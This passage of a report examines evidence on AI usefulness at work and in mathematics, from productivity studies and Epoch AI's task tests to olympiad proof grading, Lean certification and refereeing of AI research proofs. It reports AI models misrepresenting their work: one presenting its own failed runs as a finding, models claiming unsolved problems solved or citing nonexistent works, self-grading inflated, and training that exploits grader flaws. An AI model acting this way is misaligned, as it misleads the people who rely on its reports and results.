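The value figures may also be too high. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work in two of those cases, and it was confident that both people had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

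Records of actual work have a similar limitation. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts of seven of its staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimated that AI made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people choose to use an agent where it will help most.

A developer's own time savings can also create work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites data that Faros AI, which analyses software teams, had gathered from 22,000 developers by May 2026. Individual gains had lasted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

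The gains may still outweigh the losses, because the percentages measure different things. If a team spends 5% of its time on review and that share doubles, review takes up another 5% of its time. A 10% gain on the remaining work would more than make up for that. The teams also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes may have contributed. But a study that times only the person writing the code leaves out the extra time reviewers spend. Counting merged changes is also flawed, because developers can split the same work into more changes.

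### Epoch AI's own work as a test

The comparisons so far involve old models or can't separate the model's contribution from its users'. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead had current models do its staff's work. It also maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of this index.

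*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on the index were nearly the same. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor when they analysed a data center.

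*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the method, as used in an October round with earlier models. Graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share of requirements met. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The tasks range from data analysis and coding to planning research projects. The October round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

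A score of 65% or 82% doesn't mean that a model does that share of the job. The requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and a person still has to find and fix the rest. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who trusted the report would have been misled, however good the rest of it was.

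Other faults were matters of judgement. In October, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but drew a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. On the research tasks in November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and struggle to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference limits what a developer can gain by having a model check and revise its own work, because the model may not recognise a better version.

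#### How two tied models can be 17 points apart

One likely reason for the gap is that the index averages different skills. Lee breaks down the previous versions' scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the maths benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170, but on the software ones it scored 164 against Fable's 167. Two models with the same average can thus suit different jobs. Little of Epoch's work consists of maths problems with a known answer, and even a perfect benchmark of software engineering wouldn't measure whether a chart is easy to read.

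In the October round, however, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were also close on the index, and both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. So models that nearly tie on benchmarks can be equally good at this work or far apart, and two pairs of models are too few to say which is more common.

The 17-point gap may also be less stable than it looks. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, four tasks on which Fable 5.2 led by 47 points each would be enough to produce all of it. One organisation chose the tasks and set the standard, and another employer with more mathematical work might have ranked the two models differently.

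Epoch's choice of tasks also affects how the failures look. Before the October results came out, it dropped a task that asked for a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but "no model met the standard on any task" then describes only the remaining work. Measuring how much time the models save Epoch would require counting the charts as well, and timing the staff who correct the models' work on the other tasks, including those where the model scored 82%.

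## Correct final answers and complete proofs

Problems with a known answer are only a small part of mathematics. Mathematicians and their students spend much of their time on proofs, which have to show why a statement is true. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, not whether a valid proof supports it.

For example, suppose every pair of five points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle. A solver asked how many regions the lines create inside the circle might start with smaller cases. One point gives 1 region, two points give 2, three give 4 and four give 8. The number seems to double each time, so the solver answers 16.

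That is correct, but the doubling rule is false. It predicts 32 regions for six points, and there are only 31. The true number for n points is

1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4)

because every line adds one region and every crossing adds one more. C(n, 2) counts the lines, and C(n, 4) counts the crossings, since any four points on the circle produce exactly one. For five points this gives 1 + 10 + 5 = 16. An answer matcher gives the guess and the derivation the same mark, so training on final answers rewards them equally. A person marking the argument would give the guess almost nothing.

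The formula A = p·a applies here as it did for code. Now p is the share of problems with a correct final answer, and a is the share of those answers with a valid proof.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

By early 2025, the leading models did about as well as top human competitors on contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which asks only for numerical answers. In March of that year, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave such models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release, and reported the results in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). USAMO contestants qualify through earlier rounds that include the AIME, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

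Four people who had been on a national olympiad team, or close to selection for one, graded the proofs. Two of them marked each problem and gave partial credit for real progress. Each model tried every problem four times.

The six models in the first round averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42. Petrov and colleagues later added five more. Grok 3 also got 2.0, but the other four scored higher: 12.6 for a May version of DeepSeek-R1, 10.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.1 for o3 and 8.0 for o4-mini. The graders had some idea which models had written these later proofs. Of the four higher-scoring models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public.

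Problem 5 shows how little a correct answer can require. It asks for all positive integers k such that

(C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k) / (n + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer n. For n = 2 this equals (2 + 2^k)/3, which is an integer only if k is even. Trying a few more values of n suggests that every even k works, and that is the correct answer. The hard part is proving it for every n. None of the eleven models averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

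Flawed logic was the most common fault, and the models often extended a pattern from small cases without proving it. o3-mini skipped essential steps, labeling them "trivial". In all four attempts at Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the graders couldn't find. Almost all the models' answers included a claim that the problem was solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved one.

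Some faults looked like side effects of training on final answers. Developers usually tell models to put the final answer in a box, where a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. On Problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then boxed the number 2. However, Petrov and colleagues didn't compare models trained in different ways, so they couldn't establish that this training caused the faults.

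The low scores also don't isolate the gap between answers and proofs, because USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems. The models would probably have got fewer final answers right on them too.

### Proofs behind correct answers

A fairer comparison is between the proofs behind correct answers to the same problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, who had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. This implies that each judge errs about 5% of the time if their mistakes are independent.

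For the 112 problems in the corpus that have a final answer, the judges read only solutions that reached the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 got similar shares of the answers right. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

Difficulty can't explain this difference, because the models worked on the same problems. In the formula, p was about the same for the three models, but a was much lower for o3. Judged by their answers alone, the models would have seemed about equally good.

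o3 was also the only model that regularly admitted failure. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions across the corpus, 114 said that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 had written 109 of those. Even so, o3 was more likely to present a wrong proof than to admit it was stuck.

### Separate tests of answers and proofs

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested mostly the same models on answers and on proofs, with different problems for each. Their IMO-Bench, which Google DeepMind used to develop its own olympiad model, has 400 short-answer problems and 60 proof problems. The proof problems are split evenly between a basic set and an advanced one. Human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7.

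| Model | Correct answers | Proof score, basic set | Proof score, advanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

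The answer checker was a language model that compared each final answer with the correct one. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers, so it wasn't the problem.

Across the 13 models with both kinds of score, the rank correlation between answers and advanced proofs is about 0.83. But among the seven with answer scores between 60% and 74%, it is only about 0.3. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 had almost the same answer scores, yet o3 earned more than five times as many points on the advanced proofs. Grok 4 got slightly more answers right than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but its proof scores were only about half as high. As with image composition and people's votes, a difference in the checkable score predicts little about the other measure unless the difference is large.

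The results also conflict with the Open Proof Corpus on which model drops most from final answers to proofs. In the corpus, o3's proofs were much worse than those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in these results o3 beat o4-mini on both sets of proofs and roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. The marking may be one reason, since a skipped step might lose one point out of 7 on one scale and fail the whole proof on the other. The size of the drop therefore doesn't depend only on the model.

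Scores on a single olympiad are also very noisy. Two studies, one by Petrov and colleagues and one by Luong and colleagues, had people grade proofs of the six USAMO problems. o3 scored 22% in the first study and 52% in the second, while the May version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 30% in the first and 0% in the second.

Some scores may also have been higher because the models had already seen the problems. A version of Grok 4 called Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the USAMO problems, which had been public for months, but 11.1% on 18 new problems in the advanced set. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting. The new problems may instead be harder, although the IMO Gold version of Gemini dropped much less, from 69.0% to 61.1%. Google DeepMind had used this benchmark while developing that model, so the comparison isn't neutral.

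### Rewarding the proof

To train models to write proofs, developers needed a way to score the proofs automatically. Early attempts were poor. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the USAMO proofs, it gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while people had given them 0.9. o4-mini's grades were closer to the human ones but favoured OpenAI's models.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, looked for a more accurate grader. They first built ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems (separate from the proof problems in IMO-Bench). Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme specific to the problem.

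The scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, for example, breaks the proof into four steps:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials must lack the same term
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two neighbouring terms
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only real, distinct roots

A proof that stops after the second step earns at most 3 points. A language model wrote these marking schemes, and experts found about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The experts could also give credit for a valid proof that used a different method.

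o3's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.96 points when it had a reference solution and the marking scheme, and by 1.68 points when it had neither. The extra material helped most with bad proofs. Without it, o3 overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 scores and has an average error of 0.93 points.

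#### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

To see how useful the scores are, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Experts scored all 464 proofs, and several automatic graders then chose one proof per problem.

| Who chose the proof | Average expert score, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| A grader that marks proofs only as correct or incorrect | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
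| The highest expert score | 4.62 |

Selecting proofs with ProofGrader achieved 78% of the possible improvement over selecting them with the binary grader. A binary grader can't rank the proofs it marks correct, or the ones it marks incorrect. If it marks five proofs correct, it can't distinguish a complete one from one with a gap, and if it rejects all 16, the choice is random. But the binary graders in this test also had no marking scheme, and ProofGrader combined five runs, so ProofGrader's finer scale may not account for the whole improvement.

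Partial credit matters even more in training. Suppose a model writes eight proofs of a hard problem, and a grader scores them 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 out of 7. With a binary reward, all eight fail, so every advantage is 0 and GRPO reinforces none of them. The graded scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1, so the best attempt gets an advantage of +2, and the model can improve before it has written a complete proof.

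Carnegie Mellon University, Hugging Face, ETH Zürich and Numina trained QED-Nano, a small model for olympiad proofs, with ProofGrader's rubric grading as the reward, according to conference slides by Ma and colleagues. Training can also improve graders. Dekoninck and colleagues used GRPO and the human verdicts in their corpus to train a small model to judge proofs, and its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, level with o4-mini.

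#### Weaknesses of proof graders

A model that trains against a proof grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. When Ma and colleagues inspected ProofGrader's errors, they found that it overrated some proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though a central claim was false. Training would reward a model for writing more proofs like these. Choosing among 16 proofs selects for the grader's mistakes far less strongly than thousands of training updates would, so ProofGrader's good choices don't show that it would be reliable as a training reward.

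A grader can also rank models well but be unreliable on individual proofs, which are what training rewards. Luong and colleagues' grader, which sees a reference solution and grading guidelines, gave average scores that correlated with human scores at 0.93 or higher across 14 public models. In a separate test without that material, models sorted 1,000 proofs into four quality levels, and the best model chose the right level only 54% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the missing material, but averaging over 30 problems also hides many individual errors.

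Models can check their own proofs without further training. Huang and Yang built an agent that has Gemini 2.5 Pro verify and refine its proofs. In Luong and colleagues' tests, this raised the model's score from 55.2% to 69.5% on the basic set and from 17.6% to 24.8% on the advanced set. However, in the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs.

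### Olympiad proofs since 2025

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Google's model was among the first whose results the competition officially graded.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the two models' IMO results showed better reliability more than a new ability. The five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, but both models had only one submission, and their five proofs contained no logical gaps.

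A proof can also earn full marks without explaining much. On the first problem, the key step in a human reference solution takes one sentence, while both models needed paragraphs of algebra. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, an account of the contest, reports that the IMO's graders found Google's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", but that another reader found one of OpenAI's impenetrable. ProofGrader doesn't score clarity or elegance.

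Scores rose quickly after that, though they still varied widely among leading models. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or about 40 of 42 points, according to Enterprise DNA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. A jury of three AI models graded these proofs, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with the human grades from 2025.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get a perfect score at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. GMA Network reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models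 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four got the full 42 points.

For the best models, the gap between correct answers and complete proofs has nearly closed on olympiad problems, though research problems and machine-checked proofs remain harder. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, has retired its olympiad benchmarks, including the 2026 USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives saturation and possible contamination as the reasons. It also reports progress on models falsely claiming to have found proofs. GPT-6 Astra never made such a claim in 168 responses to requests to prove false research statements.

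### Why the gap narrowed

Training on final answers alone may have improved proofs. A model may get better at reaching correct answers by reasoning more accurately, which also helps with proofs. Alternatively, developers may have closed the gap by rewarding proofs directly.

On IMO-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored only 3.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on answers, but more than twice as high on advanced proofs (37.6% against 17.6%). This is weaker evidence against transfer from answers to proofs than it seems, because a small general improvement in reasoning can produce a large gain in proofs. If a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, the whole proof is right 36% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 98% raises that to 67%. The answer score might barely change, because a solver can often reach the right number despite a faulty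 step.

Differences between developers' models are harder to explain by transfer alone. If skill at finding answers determined skill at writing proofs, Grok 4 should have written proofs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and DeepSeek-R1 about as well as o3. Something else must differ between these models. It could be the rewards they trained on, their training data, or the amount of computation they use on each problem.

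The known facts about the 2025 IMO gold medals don't settle the question. Google gave its model a collection of high-quality worked solutions and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. This gave the model more help with proofs than training on answers alone would, but the help wasn't limited to a change in the reward.

Ma and colleagues write that methods based on answer rewards don't transfer to proofs, because many proof problems have no final answer to check and a correct answer can come from a bad argument. These are good reasons to want a better reward, but they don't show that a model trained on answers fails to improve at proofs.

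Some of the improvement may not need training. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini's proofs were correct about 26% of the time. When it wrote eight proofs per problem and compared them in pairs to choose the best, its success rate rose to as much as 47%. The model could already do a good part of proof-writing, but unreliably, as with many of the image skills that GenEval measures.

On balance, the evidence suggests that rewarding and selecting good proofs did more than training on answers, but it comes from finished models that differ in many ways. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same problems, with the same amount of computation and the same KL penalty. They would reward one copy for correct answers and the other according to a proof grader's scores. A third copy, without this training, would choose the best of several proofs to show the effect of selection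 alone.

People who don't know which copy wrote each proof would then grade proofs from all three on new problems. They would need to compare proofs only on problems that every copy answers correctly, since solving harder problems can alone lower the share of valid proofs. If answer training transfers, the first copy should write more valid proofs than the original model in a single attempt. If only the second copy improves, the change in reward is the better explanation. Problems without a final answer would make the test stricter, since an answer matcher can't reward any attempt at them.

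## Research proofs, machine checking and the judgement of mathematicians

Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, makes almost no mistakes, unlike the proof graders that models can learn to exploit. If mathematicians are dissatisfied with proofs that pass, errors in Lean are unlikely to be the reason.

### What Lean certifies

To use Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code, usually building on a shared library called mathlib. A small core program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a proof can't justify a step with "clearly" or "by standard arguments". A proof could still rest on an extra assumption, but Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

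Machine checking works even for proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second would take 201 days without a break. But to trust it, people need to read only the final statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms.

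Mathematicians need to read the formal statements, because Lean can't check whether a statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. If someone carelessly uses natural numbers to state that n − 5 is never negative, Lean will accept a proof, although the claim is false in ordinary arithmetic.

In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a full Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

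Certification also doesn't establish that people can follow the argument. One certified proof in the release settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", as her husband Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She had an AI model piece together two of its central claims from different parts of the text. She still thought there was a lot to learn from the paper.

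### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomials to move points. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map can be undone nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, so no two points end up in the same place.

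In July 2026, Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone comfortable with algebra can check this. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in the proof checker Isabelle the same day.

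The calculation doesn't explain why such a map exists. With polynomials of degree seven, the determinant could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the map looks like a "massive miracle" in this form, and he rebuilds it from simpler parts.

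Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. This multiplication therefore can't be undone in general.

It can be undone locally, as long as the linear polynomial's root is separate from the quadratic's roots. A small change to the polynomials moves the roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to which. (An extra condition keeps the roots apart and stops the two polynomials from being rescaled without changing their product.)

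The multiplication map has too many dimensions, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. For one kind of slice, the set of allowed pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and the restricted map becomes the counterexample after a simple change of variables.

Others had already explained the example geometrically. Tao aimed to do so with little algebraic geometry, but still had to verify the last step by calculation, without a fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, instead uses a few simple properties to explain which terms appear in the formula, but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. Mathematicians can thus be certain of a result and still disagree about how well anyone has explained it.

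### Simplifying an AI-discovered algorithm

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps by the textbook method. Many computer scientists assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and used this to argue that other problems were hard too.

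Claude found an algorithm that refutes the assumptions that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and that all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) requires essentially cubic time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their running-time exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude verified the paper's main results in Lean.

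The speedup has almost no practical value. For a billion numbers, n² is only 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, even before counting any overhead in the new method. The result matters because it shows that the assumption is false and because other people can use the idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that the idea also gives faster algorithms for many related problems, such as measuring how much two tree structures differ. They also explain why the method works. They had previously tried something similar with a different algebraic identity and failed, but the one behind the new algorithm lets them skip far more of the calculation.

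On 14 October, Karingula and Lovett (2026) published a shorter proof of the same kind of result, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. The proof centres on a way to compute only selected entries in the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Each selected entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one product of its own. Every product in the pool is used in k entries, so the pool is 6/k times as large as the set of possible entries, or about 7% when k = 81.

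Karingula and Lovett accepted weaker exponents for a simpler argument. A checker that only tests whether a proof is valid would not reward that choice, and a score based on the exponents would penalize it. Karingula and Lovett also had AI agents look for simplifications, so people didn't do all the work of making the proof easier to understand.

### Reading the Aaronson–Ambainis proof

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with exponentially fewer reads of the string than ordinary computers need. They reduced this to a conjecture about polynomials. The chance that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree at most twice the number of reads. The second conjecture says that if this polynomial varies noticeably, flipping some single bit must have a sizeable effect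 on it. An ordinary computer could then read that bit, then the next influential one, and so on until it can almost certainly predict the quantum computer's answer.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running an Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the third day of its run the system had a complete proof, which Lean accepted. The system then improved the result twice.

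Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, read the proof, sent comments and wrote an exposition for other experts. They told PSI that the proof combines several existing lines of work "in a rather magical way".

*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) gives two reasons for believing a proof that Aaronson had not yet understood when it came out. The proof had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone over it and understood it. The experts' review adds assurance even for a reader who fully trusts Lean, since experts in the subject are likely to notice if a theorem isn't the one people cared about.

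The certificate didn't stop people from misreading the result either. The theorem rules out one kind of quantum speedup, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist, and it doesn't affect the well-known quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. But one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

### How referees grade research proofs

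Most AI proofs come without a certificate, so experts have to check them. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in June, for which the organisers recruited 30 expert referees, three for each of ten problems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution.

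Solutions in the top two categories passed. Referees were to class a solution with a mathematical gap as needing only minor revisions if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below that category, however bad its writing or citations.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
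|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that ProofCouncil answered six or seven problems correctly and ChatGPT four or five. It gives ranges because some answers were close to the passing line. The organisers judged six of ProofCouncil's answers correct and five of ChatGPT's. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical fault, on a problem that ChatGPT, its main underlying model, solved.

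Two of the disputes were about solutions that would have failed under either verdict being considered. The referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 deserved major revisions or rejection. It relied on a supposedly known fact that isn't in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work. One referee placed ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 between the same two categories, because it cited a paper for the main technical result without showing how to apply it.

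Disagreement about writing had more effect on what a pass meant. UCLA's solution to Problem 7 passed even though the referees agreed that it was correct but below publication standard. ChatGPT's proof for Problem 6 was rated essentially flawless, although one referee described it as the human argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Referees found missing or wrong citations in four of ChatGPT's five passing solutions. Some solutions to Problem 2 followed a published paper so closely, without crediting it, that a journal would probably have rejected them if a person had submitted them.

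The passing standard therefore measures correctness much more than overall quality. In the next round, described in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reported in October that ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition, so at least two of its correct proofs must have been badly written.

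### Measuring readability

Referees' scores are the most direct evidence on how well AI proofs read, but they don't compare AI proofs with human ones under the same conditions. The referees' comments don't all favour human proofs, since they judged the writing in one of ChatGPT's solutions from June to be perhaps slightly better than that of a typical human solution.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures how much lemmas shorten formal proofs. When an argument needs the same fact ten times, proving it once as a lemma is shorter than repeating the proof each time. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction in length, compared with 73% for the human proofs in mathlib. Among proofs that don't call on automated tools, the figures were 55% for AI and 86% for humans.

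*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs also cite results from further back, by about 29% on average. They tend to rebuild an argument from foundations where a person would cite an established shortcut. According to the paper, this will probably make the proofs less readable, though readers who know about the tendency can anticipate it.

Both results fit what mathematicians say about AI proofs, but neither study shows that readers understood less. Polishing may also explain part of the difference. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's papers may be hard to follow because human papers often present a more refined version of the reasoning. It would be fairer to compare a new AI proof with a mathematician's first draft than with a library that many people have tidied.

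People can judge how faithfully a formal proof follows the original argument. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), 14 reviewers compared pairs of formal versions of proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the new method's versions and rated them as more faithful to the textbook's steps. A proof checker can't judge this because it accepts any valid proof of the right theorem, even one that replaces Euclid's argument with another.

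### Whether understanding can wait

One view is that correctness comes first and a good explanation can follow. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) identifies unreliability as the limit on language models' usefulness in mathematical research and offers formal proof as a remedy. PSI likewise treats the Aaronson–Ambainis question as settled. A certified theorem is useful before anyone understands it, since mathematicians can build on it and stop looking for a counterexample.

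The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding, and that people had objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted it. Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Jacobian counterexample, which came without an explanation. Abouzaid and colleagues add that finding good conjectures and definitions, which First Proof doesn't test, is at least as important as proving things.

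The three results above support the first view in one respect, because explanations followed. For the Jacobian and Aaronson–Ambainis results, they came within days of the announcement. But these were famous problems, and leading experts dropped other work to study the answers. When OpenAI released its 372 results at once, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs.

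In June, thirty referees spent two days grading 39 solutions of at most 12 pages, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, refereeing the 722 papers in OpenAI's release would take roughly 1,100 days. Lean can remove much of the work of checking correctness, but someone still has to read a proof to learn from it. AI systems can help with that reading too, as they did for Moshkovitz, and for Karingula and Lovett.

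## Training on checklists for written answers

Lean can check a proof because logic has fixed rules, but no such rules exist for most of what people ask language models to write, such as medical advice, stories or plans. To reward this kind of writing automatically, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one prompt. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Proof graders use similar marking schemes, but a proof, unlike most of this writing, is either valid or not.

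### How a rubric becomes a reward

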